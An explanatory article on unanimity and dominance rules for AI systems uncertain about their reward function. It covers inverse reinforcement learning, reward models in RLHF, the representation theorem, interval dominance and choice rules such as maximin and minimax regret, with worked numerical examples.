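# Unanimity and dominance rules for AI decisions under uncertain rewards and values

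## Why an AI may not know which reward function is right

Unanimity and dominance rules are ways to choose between options when a decision-maker has several candidate measures of how good an outcome is and does not know which is correct. Such a rule ranks one option above another only if all the measures agree. Economists and philosophers apply such rules to groups of people and to individuals with conflicting values. The rules matter for AI because developers rarely specify by hand everything a system should pursue. They often estimate it from human choices instead, and a record of human choices usually fits many different estimates.

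### Utility and reward

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Most actions can lead to several outcomes, depending on facts the chooser does not know. In the standard theory, an action's value is therefore its expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An option described as a list of outcomes with their probabilities is called a lottery.

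*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses the example of a retailer's clerk whose customer complains of a defective product. The clerk can refund the money at once, refuse, or ask the customer to send the product back for inspection. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the clerk thinks the product is 70% likely to be defective. An immediate refund has utility 6 if it is defective and −4 if it is not, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−4) = 3. Asking for the product back has utility 4 if it is defective and 1 if it is not, so its expected utility is 3.1. The clerk should therefore ask for it back, by a narrow margin.

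Adding the same constant to every utility under one function, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the ranking of lotteries. A utility of 10 under one function therefore cannot be compared with a utility of 6 under another until somebody fixes a common scale.

A reward function is the utility function that developers train or ask an AI system to maximise. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the usual setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The return is the discounted total reward along a path, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected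 return. In the simpler case of a chatbot, the reward r(x, y) is a score for answer y to prompt x, and the policy is the language model.

### Learning a reward function from people

Textbook reinforcement learning starts with a known reward. In many practical cases there is only a log of decisions by people who knew what they were doing, and inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward behind those decisions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, points out that econometricians have worked on the same problem for decades under another name. The reward is unobserved when a labour economist watches workers choose between job offers, when a health economist infers from physicians' treatment decisions how they trade risk against benefit, and when a robotics engineer watches expert pilots fly a helicopter.

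People make mistakes, so the common model of a demonstrator is a noisy one:

P(action a in state s) is proportional to exp(β · Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliable the demonstrator is. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows the choices approach the best ones. A learner can use this model to apply Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior, which gives each candidate reward a probability before any data. It then multiplies each probability by how likely the observed choices would be under that candidate, and rescales the results to sum to one. The rescaled probabilities are the posterior over rewards.

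For example, suppose two candidate reward functions are equally likely and β = 1. Under the first, going left is worth 2 more than going right; under the second, going right is worth 1 more. The demonstrator goes left. That choice had a probability of 0.88 under the first candidate and 0.27 under the second, so the candidates' probabilities change from 50% each to about 77% and 23%. The second candidate is still possible because a noisy demonstrator would sometimes go left even if going right were worth more.

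Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, run this procedure on a small grid with patches of mud, water and lava whose rewards the learner does not know. Partway through learning, the learner has a separate probability distribution over the reward for each type of ground. Bajgar and colleagues aim for a policy that, with high probability, comes within a set margin of the best one, because they doubt that picking the policy with the highest expected return under the posterior is enough where errors have serious consequences.

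For language models the usual data are comparisons. People see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit a reward model to those picks. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models from ETH Zurich, sets out the standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Further training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

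A standard reward model outputs one number per answer, with no indication of how far to trust it. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) argue for replacing that number with a probability distribution over possible rewards. Developers most often approximate this distribution with an ensemble. They train several reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points and look at how much their scores differ. Each model is then a candidate reward function.

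### Why several candidates survive the data

Some of the uncertainty comes from noise in people's choices, and not all of that noise is error. Benavoli and colleagues note that annotators usually have to pick one of the two answers even when they find them incomparable. An annotator in this position may well pick the other answer if shown the same pair again. The choices then look careless, even though the annotator had no preference between the answers.

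Reward models also learn from limited data. According to *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), even well-resourced projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of judgments, a tiny fraction of what billions of users and contexts would require. Reward models are least certain about inputs unlike anything in their training data.

Sources of information about the reward can also contradict each other. In an example from *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021), Alice says she wants the avocado toast but nearly always eats the cake. Learning from her words gives high confidence that she prefers toast, while learning from her actions gives high confidence that she prefers cake, so at least one of the two methods rests on a wrong model of Alice. Multiplying the two likelihoods does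 not help, because every candidate reward then looks very improbable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prefer to fall back on a broad distribution that covers both possibilities and the rewards in between.

In their flight-booking example, each of four flights is best under some plausible reward. Alice can choose between these flights: 1 dollar and 9 hours, 2 dollars and 5 hours, 6 dollars and 2 hours, or 9 dollars and 1 hour. She has asked for the shortest flight, which suggests a reward that penalises each hour nine times as heavily as each dollar. Her past bookings suggest the reverse. The 9-dollar flight is best under the first reward and the 1-dollar flight under the second. The other two flights are best under rewards between these extremes. The 2-dollar flight is best if an hour and a dollar count equally, and the 6-dollar flight is best if an hour counts twice as much as a dollar.

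More data would ease all of these problems to some degree, but it would not remove partial identifiability, where different reward functions fit the data equally well no matter how much data there is. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a mild example. Its predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes none of the predicted choices.

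In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what various kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward function, even when the data is infinite. One source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which assigns every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Along any endless path, the discounted additions cancel in pairs, leaving an amount that depends only on the starting state. The new reward can differ considerably from the old one at each step, but it favours the same policies, and no number of demonstrations can distinguish the two.

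Human errors can make comparisons between paths more informative. If people always picked the path with the higher return, their choices would show how they rank the paths but little about how much better one is than another. If they make more mistakes when the returns are close, in the pattern the noise model assumes, the frequency of mistakes shows how large the difference is. With unlimited comparisons between path segments of any length, these frequencies determine the reward of every step that can occur. The result is fragile because it needs infinite data and exactly that pattern of noise.

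Often it doesn't matter that several rewards fit. Skalse and colleagues stress that if all the surviving candidates have the same optimal policies in the environment where the system will work, any of them will do. The choice can matter when the system moves to a new environment. Two rewards that lead to the same cake in one kitchen may lead to different cakes in a kitchen with options the first one lacked. Skalse and colleagues prove a strong version of this for rewards that depend on the state a step leads to. Wherever the new environment's dynamics differ from the old, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can give an action any expected value. As the range of surviving candidates widens, there are fewer choices on which they all agree.

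Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the term "feasible set" for all the rewards compatible with the data. They observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from this set and treat it as the true one. Unlike a posterior, a feasible set has no probabilities attached, so an AI can use it to work out what all the candidate rewards have in common, but not what is best on average.

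### Rival hypotheses, or values that all count

A utility set is the set of candidate utility or reward functions that a decision-maker takes seriously, and people use the idea for two different situations.

The reward functions may be rival hypotheses about Alice's preferences. In that case, exactly one function describes her real trade-off between money and time, but the assistant does not know which. The number attached to each function is the assistant's credence, or the probability it assigns to that function being the true one. Further evidence, such as Alice's answer to a direct question, can rule some functions out.

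The functions may also all be correct at once. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) gives the example of a car buyer who cares about price, fuel efficiency, safety and style. Further evidence will not show that any of these concerns was a false hypothesis. The same is true of a decision made on behalf of several people, each with their own utility function. In both cases, a function's weight represents its importance or the share of people who hold it.

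When an action does badly under one function, the loss is only a risk if the functions are hypotheses about which reward is right, but it is certain if they all count. If they all count because they represent different people, a particular person bears that loss.

Training data tend to hide why people's preferences differ. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, including the annotator's identity, which of several objectives they were judging by, and noise. In the paper's example, the users of a college-admissions chatbot are mostly from high-income families. Most feedback disfavours information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to offer less of it.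 The majority gains slightly and the poorer students lose a great deal. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. Showing it produces an average gain of 1.2 units, but users prefer the answer without it by four to one.

A single reward model fitted to such data does not show that the data came from two groups. One response is to model the groups explicitly. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) drops the assumption that all annotators share one reward function and infers a hidden variable for each annotator. The two situations can also occur together, as when a system serves several people and is unsure about each person's utility function.

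### An assistant with four options

In a simple example, an assistant can do nothing (N), which is the default, or take one of three actions, A, B and C. After learning from human choices, it is left with three candidate reward functions, r₁, r₂ and r₃, with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Option | r₁ (0.5) | r₂ (0.3) | r₃ (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.8 |
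| B | 10 | 6 | −1 | 6.6 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

The expected value of B is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × (−1) = 6.6, more than twice that of A, so an assistant that maximises expected value chooses B. But B is worse than doing nothing under r₃, so by the assistant's own credences there is a one in five chance that choosing B makes things worse.

The figure of 6.6 also depends on the three functions sharing a scale. Multiplying every value under r₃ by 50 does not change how r₃ ranks the options or any lotteries over them, but it lowers the expected value of B to −3.2 and raises that of A to 12.6. If nothing in the data fixes the scale of r₃ relative to the others, the case for B rests on an assumption about that scale.

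*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, holds that maximising the expected learned reward is not enough when its variance is large, and that in safety-critical settings uncertainty should lead to conservative behaviour or human review. The variance is large for B, whose values have a standard deviation of about 4.2 across the three functions, compared with about 1.2 for A. The survey's advice does not settle how much expected value a conservative assistant should give up. B risks a small loss for a large gain, and an assistant that refuses it must choose between A, C and doing nothing.

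## The unanimity ordering over a set of utility functions

The assistant can reject C without using its credences, because action A is worth more than C under all three functions: 4 against 3 under r₁, 2 against 1 under r₂, and 1 against 0.5 under r₃. The unanimity ordering consists of exactly those comparisons that hold under every function in the set.

### Definition

Let U be the utility set. For any two options x and y,

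x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U

where x ≽ y means that x ranks at least as high as y. There are then three kinds of pair:

- If x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, x dominates y. Every function ranks x at least as high, and at least one ranks it higher.
- If both hold, every function gives x and y the same value, and they are equally good.
- If neither holds, some function favours x and another favours y, and the two are incomparable.

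In the example, A dominates C and N, and C dominates N. B is incomparable with all three because it beats each of them under r₁ and r₂ but loses to each under r₃. The ordering therefore ranks three of the six pairs. If each function belonged to a different person, this would be the Pareto ordering of welfare economics. *Multiperson utility* (Baucells and Shapley, 2008) allows incomplete rankings for both individuals and coalitions.

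The ordering is reflexive (x ≽ x) because u(x) ≥ u(x) for every function u in the set. It is also transitive, because if u(x) ≥ u(y) and u(y) ≥ u(z) for every u, then u(x) ≥ u(z) for every u. These two properties make it a preorder.

Independence holds because expected utility treats mixtures in a simple way. Suppose somebody mixes x with a third lottery z, so that x comes up with probability α and z otherwise, and then does the same with y. The difference between the two mixtures under any function u is

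u(αx + (1 − α)z) − u(αy + (1 − α)z) = α(u(x) − u(y))

The z terms cancel, and multiplying by a positive α does not change the sign. For example, a coin toss between A and B has values of 7, 4 and 0 under the three functions, while a coin toss between C and B has values of 6.5, 3.5 and −0.25. The first toss dominates the second, just as A dominates C.

The toss between A and B also dominates N, although B alone does not. Under r₃, the gain from A exactly offsets the loss from B. If the probability of B rises above one half, the toss has a negative value under r₃ and becomes incomparable with N.

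The unanimity ordering is incomplete, and economists have long doubted that completeness should be required. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, trace these doubts back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of expected utility theory. They also cite the economist Robert Aumann, who wrote in 1962 that completeness is "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, explains that completeness allows a ranking to guide every decision, while independence makes that guidance coherent. The unanimity ordering satisfies independence, so its guidance is coherent, but it cannot guide every decision.

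### The representation theorem

The unanimity ordering of any utility set is a preorder that satisfies independence. Conversely, by the representation theorem, any preorder over lotteries that satisfies independence and continuity is the unanimity ordering of some utility set. Someone whose ranking meets these conditions but is incomplete therefore behaves as if they were consulting several utility functions.

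*Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2014) states the theorem for lotteries over finitely many outcomes and credits it to *Multiperson Utility* (Shapley and Baucells, 1998) and *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004). A single utility function is enough exactly when the ranking is complete, and the theorem then reduces to the standard expected utility theorem.

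Continuity rules out sudden jumps in preference as probabilities change. In one version, if a lottery between x and y is better than z however small the chance of x, then y alone must be at least as good as z. Absolute priorities violate this condition. Benavoli and colleagues propose that an instruction to shut down should take priority over anything else an AI system is doing. Suppose the system is equally likely to obey under y and z but does its task worse under y, and is more likely to obey under x. Any chance of x, however small, then makes a lottery between x and y better than z, because it raises the chance that the system obeys. Yet y alone is worse than z. No utility set can produce that ranking, and Benavoli and colleagues instead use lexicographic utilities, a list of functions in strict order of priority.

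The proof of the theorem represents rankings geometrically. With n outcomes, a lottery is a list of n probabilities. The difference p − q between two lotteries is a list of n numbers that sum to zero. It describes the shift of probability from q to p, such as moving 10 percentage points from N to A. A shift is favourable if it leads from some lottery to another that ranks at least as high.

1. By independence, the starting lottery does not matter. Suppose that p ≽ q, and that p′ − q′ is the same shift as p − q. Mixing p and q half and half with q′ gives ½p + ½q′ ≽ ½q + ½q′. Because the shifts are equal, the left side is the same lottery as ½p′ + ½q. Taking the shared q out of both sides leaves p′ ≽ q′. A similar argument shows that the size of the shift does not matter either, so if moving 10 points from N to A is favourable, moving 1 point or 50 is too.
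2. By transitivity, two favourable shifts in a row make another favourable shift. The favourable shifts and their positive multiples therefore form a convex cone, which is a set that contains the sum of any two of its members and every positive multiple of each. Call it K. Then p ≽ q exactly when p − q is in K.
3. Continuity ensures that K includes its own boundary.
4. Take any shift d outside K. A standard theorem of geometry provides a flat surface through the origin that has K on one side and d strictly on the other. A list of n numbers, one for each outcome, describes this surface. Multiplying each number by the matching entry of a shift and adding up gives a total that is zero or more for everything in K and negative for d.

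A list with one number for each outcome is a utility function, and the total in step 4 is the change in expected utility from the shift. The set of all functions found in this way is the utility set in the theorem. A shift is favourable exactly when it does not lower expected utility under any of these functions. In the example, K contains the shift from N to A and the shift from N to an equal mixture of A and B, but not the shift from N to B alone.

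Aumann had looked for something weaker in 1962, a single function that gives x a higher number than y whenever x is strictly better. The assistant's expected value is such a function, since it ranks A above C and C above N. But it also ranks B first, and one can't tell from the expected values alone that B was incomparable with the rest.

The theorem is harder to prove with infinitely many outcomes. According to McCarthy and colleagues, the proof by Shapley and Baucells requires the cone to meet a technical condition, which always holds when there are finitely many outcomes. Dubra and colleagues cover some infinite sets of outcomes, such as all prices between 0 and 100 dollars, by assuming a stronger form of continuity. McCarthy and colleagues show that the weaker form is not enough, because with infinitely many outcomes, some rankings satisfy both it and independence but have no utility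 set. The finite version is sufficient for a chatbot whose answers have a maximum length.

### What changes the ordering and what does not

Many different utility sets produce the same ordering. Two convex sets do so exactly when they generate the same closed cone once all constant functions are added, according to a lemma that Danan and colleagues take from the earlier papers. This means that adding members together, multiplying them by positive numbers, adding constants and taking limits yields the same functions from either set. Several results that matter in practice follow from this, and each also has a short direct proof.

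**Adding a function can only remove rankings.** The definition requires u(x) ≥ u(y) for every function, so a longer list of functions is a stricter condition. Suppose the assistant starts to consider a fourth function, under which N is worth 0, A −0.1, B 5 and C 2. A is slightly worse than N under this function and further below C, so A no longer dominates either of them, and the only remaining ranking is C over N. No further function could make B comparable with A. If x and y are equal under every existing function, however, a new function that favours x removes y ≽ x and leaves x ≽ y, so x comes to dominate y.

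Unanimity can quickly become rare as the set of utility functions grows. If ten functions ranked a pair of options independently and at random, all ten would agree about one time in 500. Candidate reward functions that fit the same data should agree more often than that, at least on options similar to those in the data.

**Adding a weighted average does not change the ordering.** If x is at least as good as y under every function, it is also at least as good under any average of them with nonnegative weights. The assistant's own expected value, 0.5r₁ + 0.3r₂ + 0.2r₃, could be added as a fourth function with no effect. So x ≽ y exactly when x has at least as high an expected value as y under every assignment of weights. B fails this test against A, but only under extreme weights. If r₁ and r₂ have equal weights, B has the higher expected value as long as the weight on r₃ is below 5/7, or about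 71%.

A function that is not such an average can matter even if it seems redundant. Dropping r₂ would not change the ranking of the four options, because r₁ and r₃ already disagree about B and agree about everything else. But it would change how C compares with a lottery that has a 25% chance of B and a 75% chance of N. C is better than the lottery under r₁ (3 against 2.5) and r₃ (0.5 against −0.25), but worse under r₂ (1 against 1.5). The two are therefore incomparable, but C would dominate the lottery if r₂ were dropped.

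**Rescaling a function changes nothing.** Since neither a positive factor nor an added constant alters a function's own ranking of lotteries, neither alters the unanimity ordering. Expected values do depend on the scale. If somebody multiplies r₃ by 20, those of A and B change places:

| Option | Expected value | Expected value with r₃ × 20 |
|---|---|---|
| N | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| B | 6.6 | 2.8 |
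| C | 1.9 | 3.8 |

The switch happens at a factor of 10.5. Unlike using the unanimity ordering, maximising expected value requires knowing whether the true scale is above or below that factor.

**Credences do not affect the ordering as long as they are positive**, because they do not appear in its definition. The assistant can lower its credence in r₃ from 0.2 to one in a million without changing any ranking. If the credence then falls to zero, r₃ leaves the set. B, which the ordering could not rank before, is now best under both remaining functions and dominates every other option. Someone still has to decide which functions are credible enough to include, and credences affect the ranking only through that decision, whereas in an expected value calculation they weight each function.

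For the same reason, the sizes of gains and losses have no effect. If B were worth 10,000 under r₁ instead of 10, it would still be incomparable with doing nothing.

### Incomparable or equally good

Incomparable options are easy to mistake for equally good ones, because in both cases the ordering favours neither option. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) distinguishes the two cases using the philosopher Ruth Chang's small-improvement argument. A diner who cares only about taste samples apple pie and lemon sorbet and finds that neither tastes better than the other. Whipped cream would make the pie taste better, but the diner still does not find pie with cream better than sorbet. If the pie and sorbet had been equally good, any improvement to the pie would have made it better than the sorbet. The pie is therefore neither better than, worse than, nor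 equally as good as the sorbet.

The same test works on B and N. Raising the value of B by 0.1 under every function gives 10.1, 6.1 and −0.9. The improved B dominates the old one but is still incomparable with N, because it is still a loss under r₃. B would have to gain a full unit under r₃ to dominate N. If the two options were equally good, raising one by any amount under every function would make it dominate the other.

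It follows that incomparability, unlike equality, is not transitive. N is incomparable with B, and B is incomparable with A, yet A dominates N.

Goodman also distinguishes incomparable options from incommensurable ones, which have no common unit of measurement. If the three reward functions have no common unit, A is still better than N, but nobody can say how much better overall.

Chang herself holds instead that the pie and the sorbet are "on a par", a fourth way of being comparable, because people facing such choices sometimes rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one option. The unanimity ordering cannot represent this view because it puts every pair on which the functions disagree into one category.

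Another explanation of hard choices is ignorance. Goodman tests for this by asking whether the choice would still be hard for somebody who knew everything relevant to it. The car buyer's choice would still be hard if price, safety and the other concerns really have no fixed rate of exchange. The assistant's choice of a flight for Alice would no longer be hard, because the assistant lacks only knowledge of her true trade-off. The flights are incomparable in the assistant's ordering, but Alice may find the choice easy. Danan and colleagues count both situations as reasons to study incomplete preferences, because people can be undecided, and an observer may have only partly identified the preferences of people who are fully decided.

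A pair of options can also pass the small-improvement test when a single utility function ranks them. Benavoli and colleagues describe a person who has one utility function but cannot detect differences smaller than some threshold σ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that σ is 1, the pie is worth 5 and the sorbet 5.3. Adding cream worth 0.2 does not settle the choice, so the pair passes the test. Sharper perception would resolve this case, but not another pair in the paper, where one option has values of 9.1 and 8.88 under a person's two utility functions and the other has 9.47 and 3.05. Benavoli and colleagues call both kinds of pair incomparable, but they treat a conflict between several utility functions as the proper case of incomparability. In a simulation where the person could keep both options instead of picking one, their method recovered the two functions from 100 choices, up to changes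 that would leave the choices the same.

### Interval dominance

A stricter comparison looks only at the range of values each option can take. Option x interval-dominates y when the lowest value of x under any function is above the highest value of y under any function:

min u(x) > max u(y), each taken over all u in U

An example in Denœux (2019), *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, shows how much stricter interval dominance is than ordinary dominance. An investor compares stocks across several economic scenarios, which play the same mathematical role as utility functions. One stock pays 37, 25 or 23 depending on the scenario, and another pays 35, 20 or 23. The first stock dominates in the ordinary sense because it never pays less and sometimes pays more. It does not interval-dominate because its worst payoff, 23, is below the other stock's best payoff, 35.

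For the assistant, the values of A range from 1 to 4 and those of C from 0.5 to 3. The ranges overlap, so A does not interval-dominate C, even though A is better under every function. The ranges show how far each value can vary but not that the two values rise and fall together. An engineer who has only an error bar for each answer's score lacks this information. One who also keeps each reward model's scores can use ordinary dominance and will usually be able to rank more pairs.

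Both A and C interval-dominate N, which is worth 0 under every function. When utilities measure the gain over the default, interval dominance over the default means being strictly better under every function.

Interval dominance also depends on the scales of the functions. Adding 5 to every value under r₁ does not change what r₁ recommends, but N's values then range from 0 to 5, so A, whose lowest value is still 1, no longer interval-dominates N. Interval dominance also violates independence. On the original scales A interval-dominates N, but a coin toss between A and B, with values from 0 to 7, does not interval-dominate a coin toss between N and B, with values from −0.5 to 5. *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2008) works out which axioms let intervals of utility represent a preference, and the result requires several "sure-thing"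 axioms.

### Unanimity over beliefs

A decision-maker can be sure what it wants and unsure about the facts. The economist Truman Bewley, in a 1986 paper on what he called Knightian decision theory, kept a single utility function and replaced the single probability distribution with a set of them. McCarthy and colleagues regard his paper as perhaps the earliest explicit example of this kind of representation in decision theory. If Π is the set of beliefs and E_π stands for the expected value under belief π, then

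x ≽ y exactly when E_π[u(x)] ≥ E_π[u(y)] for every π in Π

A clerk handling a complaint that a product is defective can give an immediate refund or ask for the product back. If p is the probability that the product is defective, the refund is worth 10p − 4 and asking for the product back is worth 3p + 1, so the refund is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. If the clerk knows only that p is between 60% and 70%, the clerk should still ask for the product back, because that is better throughout the range. If the range is 60% to 80%, the two actions are incomparable. Checking the two ends of the range is enough, since every belief in between is a weighted average of them.

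Formally, this is the unanimity ordering. Each belief assigns an expected value to every action, and those assignments make up the utility set. Adding beliefs can only remove rankings, and adding averages of beliefs changes nothing. However, the beliefs share one utility function, so gains under one belief are in the same unit as losses under another. Rival reward functions may not have a common unit. Bewley also proposed a separate rule for acting on the ordering, under which an agent keeps to the status quo unless an alternative is better under every belief.

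Other authors let beliefs and utilities vary together. McCarthy and colleagues list Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), Nau (2006) and Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012) as examples. The general form uses a set of pairs, each with one belief and one utility function, and ranks x at least as high as y when x has at least as much expected utility as y under every pair.

The unanimity ordering depends on which pairs of belief and utility function are in the set. Suppose the clerk answers to two managers. One thinks the product is 80% likely to be defective and has the utility function used so far, u₁. The other thinks it is 60% likely and is less worried about refunding a product that works, so under u₂ a mistaken refund is a loss of 1 instead of 4. The table shows all four combinations of belief and utility function.

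| Belief and utility function | Refund now | Ask for it back | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, u₁ (one manager's view) | 4 | 3.4 | Refund |
| 60%, u₂ (the other manager's view) | 3.2 | 2.8 | Refund |
| 80%, u₂ | 4.6 | 3.4 | Refund |
| 60%, u₁ | 2 | 2.8 | Ask |

Both managers favour the refund, so it dominates if the set contains only their two views. If the clerk instead requires agreement across every combination of a possible belief and a possible utility function, the two actions are incomparable because of the last row, which contains a view that neither manager holds.

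## Choosing when unanimity leaves options unranked

The clerk must answer the customer even when neither action dominates the other, and the assistant must choose between A and B. Both need a choice rule, which specifies which available options an agent may choose. The table repeats the assistant's options and adds two columns that some of the rules use. An option's regret under a function is how far it falls short of the best available option under that function.

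| Option | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 10 | 6 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 |

### Maximality and E-admissibility

Maximality permits every option that no available option dominates. A dominates N and C, and nothing dominates A or B, so the assistant may choose either. If the list of options is finite, at least one always passes this test, because dominance cannot form a cycle. Denœux contrasts a maximal option with a greatest one, which is at least as good as every other option. In this example, A and B are both maximal, but neither is greatest.

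The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, E-admissibility, which permits an option only if it is best under some function in the set or some weighted average of the functions. Lederman (2023) writes in *Of marbles and matchsticks* that Levi developed his theory for people who are uncertain which value function is true, as the assistant is. B is best under r₁ and r₂, and A is best under r₃, so this rule also permits either A or B.

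Maximality and E-admissibility can disagree when there are three options. Suppose there are two functions, and x is worth (10, 0), y is worth (0, 10) and z is worth (4, 4), where the first number is the value under the first function. Neither x nor y dominates z, so maximality permits z. If the first function has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, x is worth 10w, y is worth 10(1 − w) and z is worth 4. Whatever w is, at least one of x and y is worth 5 or more, so z is never best and E-admissibility rules it out.

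If y were unavailable, however, z would be best for any w below 0.4, and if x were unavailable, z would be best for any w above 0.6. Levi's rule therefore permits z against either rival alone but not against both together. Lederman finds this implausible, since it is unclear why having both rivals available should make z unacceptable. A defender of Levi can reply that someone who picks z over both rivals is not acting on any weighting of the two functions.

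A coin toss between x and y is worth (5, 5), which dominates z. More generally, with finitely many options and functions, if no weighting makes an option best, some random mixture of the available options beats it under every function. So if an agent can randomise and counts these mixtures among its options, every option that passes maximality also passes E-admissibility.

Neither rule settles the choice between A and B, but *Partially Dominant Choice* (Gerasimou, 2015) analyses one that does. That rule selects an option that is not worse than anything on the menu and is better than something on it. A qualifies because it is better than N and C, while B is not better than any of the other three. Gerasimou offers the rule as an explanation of the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option to a menu draws people towards a similar but better one. This dependence on the menu is a drawback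 for the assistant, because the rule selects A over B only when N or C is available, and the assistant was never going to choose either of those.

### Rules that favour a single option

Under the **default-keeping rule**, the assistant leaves the default only for an option that dominates it. This adapts Bewley's status quo rule from beliefs to reward functions. If the default is N, both A and C dominate it. A also dominates C, so the assistant chooses A.

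This rule needs no common scale, but it needs a default, and the choice of default can decide the outcome. If B were already under way and counted as the default, the assistant would continue B, because nothing dominates it. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) points out that some sets of options have no obvious status quo. And if every alternative to N resembled B, the assistant would never do anything.

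**Maximin** picks the option with the highest minimum value, here A. Unlike unanimity, it compares values across functions, so its choice depends on how those functions are scaled. For example, adding 5 to every value under r₃ raises A's minimum to 2 and B's to 4, so maximin then picks B.

One way to prevent this is to set the value of the default, N, to 0 under every function. N's lowest value is then 0, so maximin never picks an option that any function ranks below N. Multiplying the functions by different positive numbers therefore cannot make maximin choose B, though it can still affect which of the options that dominate N maximin picks.

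**Minimax regret** picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. A falls 6 short of B under r₁, while B never falls more than 2 short of the best option, so this rule picks B. Adding a constant to a function doesn't change the choice, because regret depends only on differences, but multiplying a function by a positive number can. For example, multiplying r₃ by more than 3 raises B's largest regret above 6, so the rule picks A.

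Adding an option can also change which option minimax regret picks, even when it does not pick the new one. In Denœux's stock-picking example, one stock pays 49, 70 or 2 depending on the economic scenario, and another pays 22, 76 or 25. Their largest regrets are 26 and 27, so the investor buys the first. Then a new stock appears that pays 100 in the second scenario and nothing in the other two. Its own largest regret is 49, but it raises the first stock's largest regret to 30 and leaves the second's at 27, so the investor now buys the second stock.

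Someone without credences might average the functions with equal weights. Denœux objects that the result depends on how finely the possibilities are divided. In the stock example, splitting the first scenario into versions with and without life on Mars changes which stock has the highest average. An ensemble of reward models has the same problem, because two nearly identical models count twice in an average. Duplicates don't affect unanimity, maximin or minimax regret.

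Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz looked for rules that avoid both problems. As Denœux reports, they showed that if a rule respects dominance, ignores duplicates and labels, and is not affected by added options in this way, then under some regularity assumptions it can depend only on the best and worst value of each option. One such rule, the Hurwicz criterion, gives weight α to the worst value and 1 − α to the best. A then scores 4 − 3α and B scores 10 − 11α, so the assistant chooses B when α is below 0.75. Maximin is the case where α is 1.

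### One ranking to defend and another to act on

Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, give an argument for combining unanimity with maximin. They describe a decision-maker with two rankings. The first contains only the comparisons the decision-maker could convince anybody else to accept, and it may be incomplete. The second contains the comparisons nobody could convince the decision-maker to give up, and it is complete because the decision-maker has to act.

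Their decision-maker has one utility function and is unsure about the facts, like the clerk. The first ranking satisfies independence but need not be complete. The second is complete but satisfies independence only in a weaker form. Two axioms connect them:

- **Consistency:** if the first ranking puts x at least as high as y, so does the second.
- **Caution:** if the first ranking does not put a gamble at least as high as some sure outcome, the second puts the sure outcome at least as high as the gamble.

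Given these axioms and some standard conditions, both rankings come from a single set of beliefs. The first ranking is unanimity over that set, and the second is maximin, which ranks each action by its lowest expected utility across the set.

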